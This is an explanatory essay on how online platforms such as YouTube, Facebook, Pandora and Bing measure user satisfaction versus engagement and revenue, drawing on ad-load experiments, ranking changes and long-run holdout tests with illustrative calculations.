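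Sahni and Zhang argue that ads help users find good new websites that the ordinary results don't yet rank highly. Search engines judge a website partly by how many others link to it, so a good new site can take a long time to rise, but its owner can buy an ad in the meantime. Consistent with this, the newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent, and the effect on searches was larger in states where more local businesses had recently set up websites.

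The researchers in this experiment inferred users' preferences from use, assuming that people use a product more when they like it, and did not ask users whether they were satisfied. The result also applies only to ads near the cutoff for the main column. "We are not saying that all search ads are good," Sahni told Kinni (2024) in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*.

### The load that earns most and the load that users prefer

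These experiments measure how users respond to ads. How many ads a firm should then show depends on what it wants to achieve, and a simplified model shows how far its best choice can be from its users'. Suppose that ads are purely a nuisance and that each additional ad per hour removes the same share, k, of the use that the service would have without ads. With a ads per hour, use is 1 − ka. If advertisers pay a constant price per ad, revenue is proportional to the number of ads per hour times the hours of use:

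revenue ∝ a(1 − ka)

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2ka, which is zero when ka is one half. Revenue therefore peaks at a = 1/(2k), where the ads have driven away half of all use.

Users lose more than half of the service's benefit to them, because they spend fewer hours on it and the added ads make each remaining hour worth less. If ads act like a price per hour, the total benefit to users is proportional to (1 − ka)².

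| Use lost because of ads | Revenue, as a share of its maximum | Benefit to users, as a share of the benefit without ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 81% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 6% |

A firm that has gone past the peak, to the bottom row, loses money by doing so. Good long-run experiments would reveal this, and the firm would cut its ads out of self-interest. But it would stop at the row where half of use is gone. Going back to a loss of 25% would more than double the benefit to users and cost the firm a quarter of its revenue. Better measurement would give it no reason to do that, because it would be measuring its own optimum more accurately. (Users in the model would like no ads at all, but then someone would have to pay for the service in another way.)

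Applying the model to Pandora's results shows that the loss of listeners can be a weak restraint on ad load. If the linear trend continued indefinitely, revenue would peak at about 26 ads an hour, roughly seven times the usual load. This figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast, because Pandora tested nothing above an average of 5.0 ads an hour and could not fill all the slots it already had.

The constant price is the least realistic part of the model. If the price per ad fell at the same rate as use, revenue would be proportional to a(1 − ka)², and it would peak when a third of use was gone. Goodman and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram both show far fewer ads than their users' sensitivity alone would justify, and they considered three possible reasons:

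- When one person uses a social network less, their friends have less reason to visit, so the full loss is larger than an experiment on separate individuals measures.
- Selling more ads can lower the price of each.
- Advertisers may treat Facebook and Instagram as substitutes, so extra ads on one can reduce what Meta earns on the other.

The last two would hold ad loads down even if the ads didn't bother anyone. In simulations for *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) found that splitting Facebook from Instagram would increase ad loads, which would hurt users and benefit advertisers.

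The conflict remains even when some ads are useful. Suppose people use a search engine most when it shows four ads per page. Near that number, adding an ad barely changes how much they use it but brings in more money. Unless the price per ad falls quickly, the firm will add a fifth ad and probably more. Up to the fourth ad, the firm's interests match its users', which may be what Sahni and Zhang observed. They compared the usual ad load only with a lighter one, so they couldn't tell whether the search engine already showed more ads than users would prefer.

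A firm can also set a different ad load for each person. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, a platform earns most by showing more ads to people whose use of the platform responds less to ads. Their Facebook data fit this pattern. Ads made up about 13% of the average feed, but the share was almost 2 percentage points lower for people predicted to be more sensitive to ads than the median user.

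The researchers do not regard ad funding as exploitation. In their simulations, charging a subscription would earn Facebook about the same and leave users worse off, because a fee deters people far more than ads do. Still, the pattern means that people who would cut back their use get fewer ads than people who would tolerate them. Some of those who tolerate more ads may not mind them, while others may dislike them as much as the people who would cut back, but have no other easy way to keep in touch with their friends.

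## YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has twice decided that it was measuring the wrong thing, whereas the firms that ran the ad experiments already knew what they wanted to measure, such as revenue or hours of listening. In 2012 YouTube shifted its recommendations from clicks towards time spent watching, and around 2017 it began to use viewers' ratings of what they had watched. Both times, the company said the old measure had favoured videos people didn't value. This is a good example of a platform correcting itself, although most of the evidence comes from YouTube's own staff.

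### Clicks and misleading thumbnails

Before 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views, so a video did well if people clicked on it. Before clicking, viewers have little to go on except a title and a thumbnail. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by YouTube vice-president Cristos Goodrow, describes someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who opens a video that seems to show them, finds a fan talking about the match in a bedroom, and tries another with the same result. If the platform counts clicks, each of these videos counts as a success, and a viewer who opens five videos to find the highlights adds five times as much to the total as one who finds them straight away.

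Some uploaders exploited this, including the "Reply Girls". In an interview with WNYC Studios about them, Goodrow compared recommending videos to selling cameras. A salesperson usually tells you which model most people buy, but it would be more useful to know how much customers liked the camera afterwards. YouTube used watch time to estimate how much viewers liked a video. The comparison is imperfect because watch time measures how long people watched, not whether they were glad they did.

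In March 2012, YouTube was updating its related and recommended videos, according to its *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012), which gave partners watch-time data for the first time. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, another 2012 post, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that led people to watch for longer, counting the time they spent on whatever they watched next. Some creators had shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others had made theirs longer. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily help.

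The post treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. It also said that longer viewing would give YouTube's partners more chances to earn money, and that YouTube had a lot of growing to do because households watched several hours of television a day. The new measure therefore suited the company's business at least as well as the old one.

Views dropped 20% immediately after the switch to watch time, according to YouTube's 2021 account. The company's 2012 post says that total watch time rose immediately and kept rising. But Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a press report from the time, says that views and total time on the site were both down, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

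If views fall by 20%, the average view has to become 25% longer to keep total watch time the same. A rise from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes is 17%, which would leave the total about 7% lower. But Softpedia also gives an earlier average of 2.96 minutes, and a rise from there to 3.95 would leave the total about 7% higher. Softpedia may also have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, which had begun in January. It isn't possible to tell from these figures which account is right.

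It is also unclear whether the switch made people return more often. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's post as evidence of a long-term increase in retention, but the post gives no retention figures. Goodrow wrote only that YouTube believed giving viewers more value mattered more than the lost views.

Accepting the drop in views took some willingness to look worse. Goodrow later told Business Insider that YouTube was not trying to maximize views. At the time, the press was comparing YouTube with Facebook, which counted three seconds of any video as a view. But longer viewing gives YouTube more places to put ads, so the switch may have cost it little or no revenue.

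### Watch time and wasted evenings

Watch time helps with the Wimbledon problem, because people soon leave a video that isn't what they expected. But it cannot distinguish an enjoyable evening from one the viewer later regrets. Goodrow's example was staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

*YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (Arab News, 2017) reports that Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommendation system, said he had watched a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and thought it was really good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he liked it. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. YouTube introduced a change to address these problems in January 2017.

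YouTube began surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos people would rank among their best, and gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for various reasons. The choice of signals mattered because recommendations by then produced 70% of all watch time, up from 40% in early 2014.

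YouTube had added survey answers to its ranking formula, but the same report says its chief goal was still to maximize viewing time. Surveys can serve that goal, since people may watch more over the years if they are glad to have seen what YouTube recommends. But adding them doesn't show how much viewing time the company would give up for satisfaction if the two conflicted.

YouTube then changed some of its broader targets too. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that it had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. The metrics affected search results, ads and payments to creators as well as recommendations. The journalists' anonymous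 sources said the company had not yet decided how to define quality. YouTube declined to comment.

By 2021, YouTube had publicly defined "valued watchtime" as the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube also asks people to explain high and low ratings, for example by saying that a video was inspirational or meaningful. It is unclear whether this metric grew out of the similarly named "quality watch time".

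Four stars may not be a demanding standard. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it was hard to get people to choose anything other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This is why some surveys offer mostly positive options. A 2018 YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". If almost everyone who answers gives a video four or five stars, its valued watchtime is nearly the same as its ordinary watch time, so the survey adds little information.

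### From a few survey answers to a ranking score

Most viewers never rate what they watch. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), describe a large recommendation system at Google, which they don't name, whose users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw. To rank videos, the system needs an estimate for every pairing of a viewer and a video, including videos that nobody has rated. It obtains one in four steps:

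1. The platform asks randomly chosen viewers to rate a video they watched recently.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the rating from data about the viewer, the video and the context, such as the viewer's favourite topics, the video's popularity and the time of day.
3. When someone opens the app, the network predicts how that person would rate each video the platform might show.
4. The ranking formula combines this prediction with others, such as the chance of a click.

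YouTube describes a similar process in its 2021 post and says it keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check the predictions against them. Meta also uses predicted survey answers on Facebook and Instagram.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how a large video platform can predict several things at once. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) identifies the platform as YouTube and sorts its objectives into engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. Cunningham and colleagues add that the satisfaction objectives include survey answers.

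In this system, the objectives share a set of small neural networks called experts, and each objective combines the experts' outputs differently. This can help with the shortage of ratings, because patterns the experts learn from plentiful click data may also help predict survey answers. The system is also designed to correct for biases in user behavior. For example, people may click on the first video partly because it is first, and a model that ignored this would overestimate the video's appeal.

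An invented example shows how a survey prediction can change the order of two videos. Suppose the score is

score = P(click) + expected minutes + w × P(four or five stars)

Expected minutes means the chance of a click times the predicted viewing time after it. The platform chooses w, the weight on the survey prediction.

| | Celebrity argument | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.10 | 0.06 |
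| Predicted minutes watched after a click | 6 | 9 |
| Expected minutes per recommendation | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Score without the survey prediction | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of four or five stars | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Score with w = 1 | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The argument video ranks higher on clicks and on minutes watched, but the guitar lesson ranks higher once the survey prediction is added to the score with a weight (w) of 1. With a weight of 0.5, the argument video would still rank higher, by 1.025 to 1.00. The guitar lesson moves ahead when w exceeds 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67.

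The weight matters even more when the predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with survey answers. At that correlation, if 70% of answers were four or five stars and the predicted chances of such an answer were correct on average, about two-thirds of the predictions would lie between 61% and 79%. Most videos would have similar predicted satisfaction, so a small weight on the predictions would rarely change which video came first. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction even when survey answers have very little effect on what people see.

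YouTube does not publish the weights of its ranking signals. It said in its 2021 post that it has no set formula, because the importance of each signal depends on the viewer. For example, if someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate one star, the system gives their shares less weight.

*Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a method for learning how to combine predictions of short-term behaviour, such as clicks and watch time, to maximize long-term satisfaction, instead of setting the weights by hand. The method also accounts for people who leave one part of a video service and later return through another. It still needs a measure of long-term satisfaction to learn from, and choosing that measure remains difficult.

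YouTube's help page now lists two goals for its recommendation system, which are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. YouTube's *Recommendations* page says that the system uses viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys, and considers the reputation and quality of channels. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) summarises an interview in which Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said the company wanted to know how people feel about the time they spend. Clicks and watch time remained important. YouTube had also started using large language models to better understand a video's content and who might like it.

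*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) reports on Watch Next, the system that suggests videos beside the one playing. The researchers trained it to make four extra predictions, including whether someone would like a video or subscribe to the channel. The ranking formula didn't use these predictions, but learning to make them improved the predictions it did use and produced significant gains in live tests. The team measured the effect across all of YouTube, because a change to Watch Next can also affect how people use the homepage or the feed of short videos. This avoids counting viewing that only moved from one part of YouTube to another as a gain.

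### Changes that YouTube tested over longer periods

YouTube's clearest evidence that short tests can mislead comes from a smaller change in 2015, when it began to demote the sensationalistic, tabloid-style videos that staff had noticed on people's homepages. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's account of the result in a book by the investor John Doerr. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still got the old ranking.

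A team that judged the change by three weeks of watch time would have rejected it. This sign reversal supports the first three premises of the self-interest argument: the tabloid videos reduced viewing in the long run, YouTube detected the loss, and demoting them raised watch time. People may have learned to expect better videos on the homepage and so used it more, much as Google's searchers learned to click on ads when the ads improved, but the result alone can't confirm this.

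The size of the eventual gain is less certain. In its 2021 post, YouTube says that demoting such videos increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention an initial loss. Both accounts could be right if a 0.5% loss became a 0.5% gain. If the change was steady, watch time would have returned to its starting point after about seven weeks. But since both accounts give the same figure, one may be a garbled version of the other. Neither Cunningham and colleagues' summary nor the post gives a margin of error.

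YouTube also tested whether people would prefer more varied recommendations. A system that scores each video separately tends to produce a page of near-duplicates, since someone who is likely to enjoy one cooking video is likely to enjoy ten more. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, addressed this with a model that scores sets of videos. In its standard form, the score for a pair is

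score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Here q₁ and q₂ measure how well each video suits the viewer, and s measures how similar the videos are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the best video has a q of 1.0. Pairing it with a near-copy (q = 0.9, s = 0.9) gives a score of 0.81 × 0.19, or 0.15. Pairing it with a quite different video (q = 0.7, s = 0.2) gives 0.49 × 0.96, or 0.47. The model therefore ranks the second pair well above the first, even though the near-copy is the better video on its own.

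Wilhelm and colleagues report that the change substantially increased engagement in both the short and long term. Unlike the tabloid demotion, it looked good from the beginning, so a short test would also have led YouTube to the right choice.

Higher engagement could still mean that people were spending more time than they wanted to. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a later YouTube system that estimates what someone might want from a visit and fills the page one position at a time, updating its estimate after each choice so that the page covers several possible intentions. In live experiments, the system increased both daily active users and enjoyment. This is better evidence of user value than a rise in minutes, because people said they enjoyed their visits and also chose to come back.

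Together, these tests show that YouTube can find changes that benefit both its viewers and its business. They don't show how often it makes such changes, because companies rarely publish tests in which satisfaction rose and viewing fell.

### Which viewers answer

Surveys are supposed to correct for the flaws in clicks and watch time as measures of satisfaction, but the people who answer them aren't typical. In the Google system that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, satisfied users were more likely to respond. A model trained on survey answers can therefore overestimate how satisfied people who rarely respond will be with a video.

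The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a platform sends 500 surveys to devoted fans, who answer 3% of them and give an average of 4.8 stars. It sends another 500 to casual viewers, who answer 1% and give an average of 3.8. That produces 15 answers from fans and 5 from casual viewers, with an overall average of 4.55. Weighting each answer by one divided by its group's response rate makes the two groups count equally and lowers the average to 4.3.

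In a live test, ranking with the corrected model significantly reduced engagement that users found unsatisfying. The improvement was largest among users who seldom answered surveys, while those who answered most often had slightly more unsatisfying engagement than before. The correction depends on using the platform's data to predict who will respond. If two viewers look identical in that data but only the happier one answers, reweighting can't correct for the other's missing opinion.

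*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that survey results can be biased even in a randomized A/B test if the new version changes who responds. Suppose half the users in each group would give five stars and half would give three. If everyone is equally likely to respond, the average is 4. If the new version makes the three-star users half as likely to respond, without changing anyone's opinion, its average rises to 4.33 and users appear more satisfied.

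Some people also use ratings to show loyalty or to protest. Bergen and Shaw report that devoted fans typically give their favourite stars glowing survey responses, including stars whose videos trouble critics and advertisers. In December 2018, many viewers clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own year-in-review video because they objected to the company's policies towards creators.

### Advertisers, critics and satisfied viewers

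YouTube presents these changes as attempts to serve viewers better, but some coincided with outside pressure. Survey-based recommendations began in January 2017, or in 2016 according to a spokeswoman whom Bergen and Shaw quote, so the advertiser boycotts that began in March 2017 can't have caused that change. But Bergen and Shaw write that YouTube introduced the later metrics after a series of scandals, and that these metrics were supposed to reward videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public.

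Pressure from advertisers fits Clegg's version of the self-interest argument, but YouTube may have been fixing what advertisers and the press disliked rather than what viewers regretted. According to Arab News, Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013, told reporters he feared the company would not act until public outcry became severe or its existing methods hurt watch time.

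Satisfaction surveys can make misinformation worse. If someone says that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best they saw that week, the system recommends it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow acknowledged this in 2017, saying that YouTube would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down but that people report being satisfied with all sorts of things.

YouTube later began overruling satisfaction ratings. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and YouTube trains software to apply similar judgements across the site. It then demotes what it calls borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. YouTube reported in its 2021 post that after it began demoting these videos in 2019, the time people in the United States spent watching them through recommendations from channels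 they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

The post also says that most viewers don't want such videos and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside them, so each view is a lost chance to earn money. Together, these commercial reasons may have been enough to justify the change. But a personalised system can find the small minority who do want the videos. Neither their watch time nor their survey answers would have shown a problem, so YouTube had to use its own judgement about what was true or harmful.

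## Ranking and notification changes whose effect reversed with time

YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos reduced watch time for a few weeks and then increased it. Facebook saw a similar pattern in two experiments that lasted a year or more, one on feed ranking and one on notifications. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, found that people search more when the results are bad, at least until they lose patience. The Bing cases come from detailed conference papers, but the public accounts of the Facebook experiments are much less detailed and omit the size of the eventual effects.

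### Two years without Facebook's clickbait filters

Facebook's ranking formula includes quality terms, which lower the scores of posts that look like spam or clickbait. To measure the effect of these terms, Facebook gave a random group of users a formula with fewer of them, in an experiment called the minimum integrity holdout. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

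Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) gives two signs of clickbait: a headline that withholds information needed to understand the story, such as who fell over on the red carpet, or one that exaggerates, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" An ad farm is a website that exists mainly to show ads. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reports that disreputable publishers have long bought cheap clicks on Facebook, using tricks such as cropping a picture so that people have to click to see all of it.

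After one month, users without the quality terms were more active by most measures, and their impressions (the number of items that appeared on their screens) were up by about 0.4%. A team that judged the terms by an ordinary test would have removed them. After two years, though, users without the terms were less active overall than other users.

The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal Facebook document. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues repeat it without giving its size or a margin of error. It is also unclear which of the missing terms caused the decline. The terms against clickbait and ad farms had the biggest impact, but that doesn't prove they caused the decline two years later.

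The experiment may understate the terms' value. Only a small group saw the weaker ranking, so publishers kept writing for the normal one. If Facebook had dropped the terms for everyone, publishers would have had a reason to produce more clickbait. Ravi Iyer worked at Meta for four and a half years and helped write the workshop paper. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, he says publishers told the company that its incentives led them to put out things they weren't proud of.

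Iyer also explained that a firm might not act on such a result because nobody really knows what will be good in two years, which makes it hard to persuade a colleague to accept worse metrics this quarter. His co-author Jonathan Stray added that smaller and newer platforms can't run experiments of this size, and that the large ones keep their results secret. Both points weaken the second premise of the self-interest argument, that a firm can detect a loss and trace it to its cause. Facebook could detect and trace the loss because it had an enormous number of users and left the experiment running.

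In July 2025, Meta removed ad farms and more than a dozen other categories from its public list of content that it demotes, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. It gave no reason for removing ad farms. When it removed other categories in earlier years, it sometimes said that it no longer demoted the content and sometimes that it now handled the content through personalized ranking. Clickbait was not among the categories removed in July. Three months earlier, Meta had announced new penalties for accounts that post long, distracting captions full of hashtags or captions unrelated to the picture (*Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook*, 2025).

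### Why tempting posts disappoint

People on Facebook, as on YouTube, click before they know what they will get, so a model that predicts clicks may learn what makes a post tempting rather than what people are glad they opened.

| | Plain headline | Clickbait headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 people who see it | 100 | 140 |
| Share of those who click and are glad they did | 80% | 30% |
| Clicks that people are glad of | 80 | 42 |

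The clickbait headline gets 40% more clicks in a short test, but about half as many satisfied readers. If such headlines fill the feed, people may become less willing to click on anything. A 29% drop in clicking would erase the gain, since 140 × 0.71 is about 100. AdExchanger reports that in 2014 Facebook began to look for clickbait by comparing the number of clicks on an article with how long people spent reading it and how often they shared it.

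Many of the platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and they described the relationship as large and as an important problem in ranking. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with high predicted engagement were more likely to rate as low quality on the company's own scoring system. Another found that the top 1 or 2% of posts by number of people reached were more likely than average to be ones that users called "bad for the world" in surveys.

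The pattern seems strongest for posts about politics and health, and for posts that spread through long chains of sharing. In a 2022 survey, people saw tweets from their own timelines and were asked whether they wanted to see more of that type. Their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets, although Twitter had selected all the tweets by predicted engagement.

Some evidence favors the platforms' usual ranked feeds over chronological ones. When Facebook and Instagram gave people a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. People with a chronological feed on Twitter saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets. But the ranked feeds used quality terms as well as engagement predictions.

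Studying only the posts that people see can also mislead. Suppose a platform has 100 posts, 25 for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so that engagement and quality are unrelated. The feed leaves out only the posts that are low on both. Half of the 50 high-engagement posts in the feed are high-quality, compared with all 25 of the low-engagement ones. Someone who looked only at this feed would conclude that engaging posts are worse, but the pattern comes entirely from how the platform selected posts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but say that the workshop's participants felt they often had enough evidence of a real negative relationship between engagement and quality.

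Where the relationship is real, adding a quality term to the ranking will usually reduce engagement at first, because it pushes down some of the posts that people are most likely to click on. Whether engagement recovers depends on whether better posts bring people back more often. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to quality or relevance signals among the few areas where short-term and long-term effects relatively often have opposite signs, although their workshop considered such reversals rare overall.

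### Sending fewer notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app within seconds, so sending more of them tends to look good in a short test. But Eugene Yan points out in *Push Notifications* that people who get too many irrelevant ones may later ignore them, turn them off or delete the app. The app then can no longer reach them with notifications they would have wanted.

In one experiment, Facebook filtered notifications so that users received only relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues describe the experiment in two sentences, based on an account that Meta's analytics staff published in 2022, and give neither the size of the effects nor the number of users. The result may mean that people had begun to trust notifications again, but the summary has no data on whether they opened more of them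 or turned them off less often.

Facebook's users got fewer notifications and eventually used the product more, as the self-interest argument predicts. To see that gain, the company had to keep the filter on while time spent was down, and a team that needed a result within a few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

Instagram found a way to send fewer notifications without the initial loss. Its earlier system chose notifications by how likely someone was to click. But a person who opens Instagram every morning may click on a notification when they would have visited anyway. Suppose this person visits on 92% of days with a notification and 90% of days without one, while someone else visits on 35% of days with one and 20% without. The first person is more likely to respond, but a notification raises their chance of visiting by only 2 percentage points, compared with 15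 for the second.

Meta (2022) reported that a model of how much each notification added to engagement let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications than the click model, with no decline in engagement. This was not an effect that reversed with time, because many of the notifications had never increased use of Instagram. The company could have discovered this with a short experiment that withheld some of them at random.

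### Bad results and more searches

A bug at Bing once gave users in an experiment very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). People who couldn't find what they wanted rephrased their queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more useful relative to the results.

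This was awkward for Bing, whose executives had set its share of all searches and its revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals. If teams had judged experiments by those figures, the best way to meet their targets would have been to make the search engine worse. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, looked for a better measure by breaking the number of queries into three parts:

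queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user therefore became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

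Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. Bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, so the monthly total rises to 22 and a short test shows a 10% gain. If people later cut back to 8.5 sessions, the total drops to 18.7. Of the three measures, only sessions per user never rises in response to the bad results.

Kohavi and colleagues argued that people would search less if the bad results continued, but they didn't report a later drop in searches among those who encountered the bug. The bug therefore shows that a worse product can raise a firm's main metrics, but it doesn't show that those gains reverse with time.

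From January to March 2011, Microsoft researchers deliberately gave some users of a large search engine an older, less sophisticated ranking system for 47 days. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, analysed the results for 2.2 million people, divided about equally between the old and current systems. They don't name the search engine, but Sigerson and colleagues identify it as Bing. On the older system, a search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's homepage first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page. Most searches were less badly affected, and many of the most common searches still had the same top three results.

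People shown the worse results had to work harder from the first day, when they entered over 2% more different queries per session than the control group. The number stayed about 1% higher for the first two weeks. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, but the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, people shown the worse results used the search engine on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the control group, a difference of 0.335%. They were no more likely to stop using it altogether.

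Song and colleagues conclude that engagement increased significantly in the short term. Their analysis shows this clearly for queries per session. For sessions per user, they report statistical significance only for the later fall, so the three-day rise may have been chance. Their evidence better supports a narrower finding that people immediately searched more per visit and later visited less often.

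The effects were much larger among people who had clearly run into bad results. Song and colleagues identified about 450 queries for which the old system did far worse, then followed about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of these searches after the third week. People with the old system made more distinct queries than the control group for six or seven days, then fewer. Their daily sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later. The researchers chose these people after the experiment, so the figures are less reliable than those for the whole sample.

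These people also changed what they searched for. At first, about 40% of their queries were navigational, or searches for a particular site such as Facebook or Amazon. By day 40, up to 64% were, which suggests that they no longer trusted the search engine with difficult questions. The share of queries that led to a click fell in the first week and then recovered, because easy searches usually end in a click, so a manager who watched only the click rate would have thought the problem had gone away.

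The damage from a bad experience can persist after the product improves. In one 47-day experiment that Kohavi and colleagues describe, which may well be the same one, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear after the experiment ended. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their use still hadn't fully recovered after three months. This resembles the ads blindness that Google measured.

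Sessions per user has a serious drawback as a measure, which is that small changes in it are hard to detect. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

A longer test includes more users, which normally makes the margin of error smaller. But the gap between occasional and heavy searchers also grows over time, so the standard deviation rises faster than the mean. At Bing the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the margin changed by less than 10% over 31 days. Bing therefore had to include more people in the experiment each day to get a more precise answer.

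Song and colleagues deliberately made search ranking worse and needed 2.2 million people to detect the resulting fall of a third of 1% in active days. A smaller search engine could accidentally make an equally bad change and have too few users to detect the loss.

They also tried to predict which people would search less the following week. A person's earlier number of sessions predicted this with about 50% accuracy, roughly the same as guessing. A model that used 60 pieces of information, many of them about clicks and failed searches, reached 72%. This suggests that signs of frustration appear before people cut back. The researchers did not test whether they could predict how a particular change would affect people, which is a different task.

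### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook has also made changes that it expected from the start to reduce use. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passively consumed videos and articles. He said research linked contact with people we care about to well-being, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The Wall Street Journal later reported, based on leaked documents, that the company was also worried that people were posting and commenting less.

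Later that month, Facebook said it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That figure covers changes made in the last quarter of 2017, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ranking change Zuckerberg had just announced.

Facebook measured how the new ranking affected satisfaction by comparing users with a holdout group. In one 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, Cunningham and colleagues report. If 20% of users had given the top answer before, this would bring the share to 20.1%. According to an internal document from 2019, the effects were not statistically significant, or barely so, on three measures: satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to the user.

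A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the recent ranking changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small. So the changes probably didn't make the average person noticeably happier or unhappier.

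Facebook's users affect one another, so this comparison would miss any benefit or harm that spread to both groups. People in the holdout group still had friends who saw the new feed and might post more because of it, and they read publishers who had adapted to it. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people.

Facebook's new ranking replaced one kind of engagement with another that the company considered more meaningful, but the negative relation between engagement and quality affected the new kind too. A post can attract comments because it starts a friendly conversation or a fight. Facebook found that it couldn't rely on the new kind of engagement for every subject, and in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently.

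### Asking people whether they will come back

A platform can't tell from comments whether users are having a good conversation or quarreling, but it can ask them in a survey. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also used clicks on the X that removes a post to predict which posts people would dislike. With this change, the score on its "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

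However, participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that a firm can try different wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

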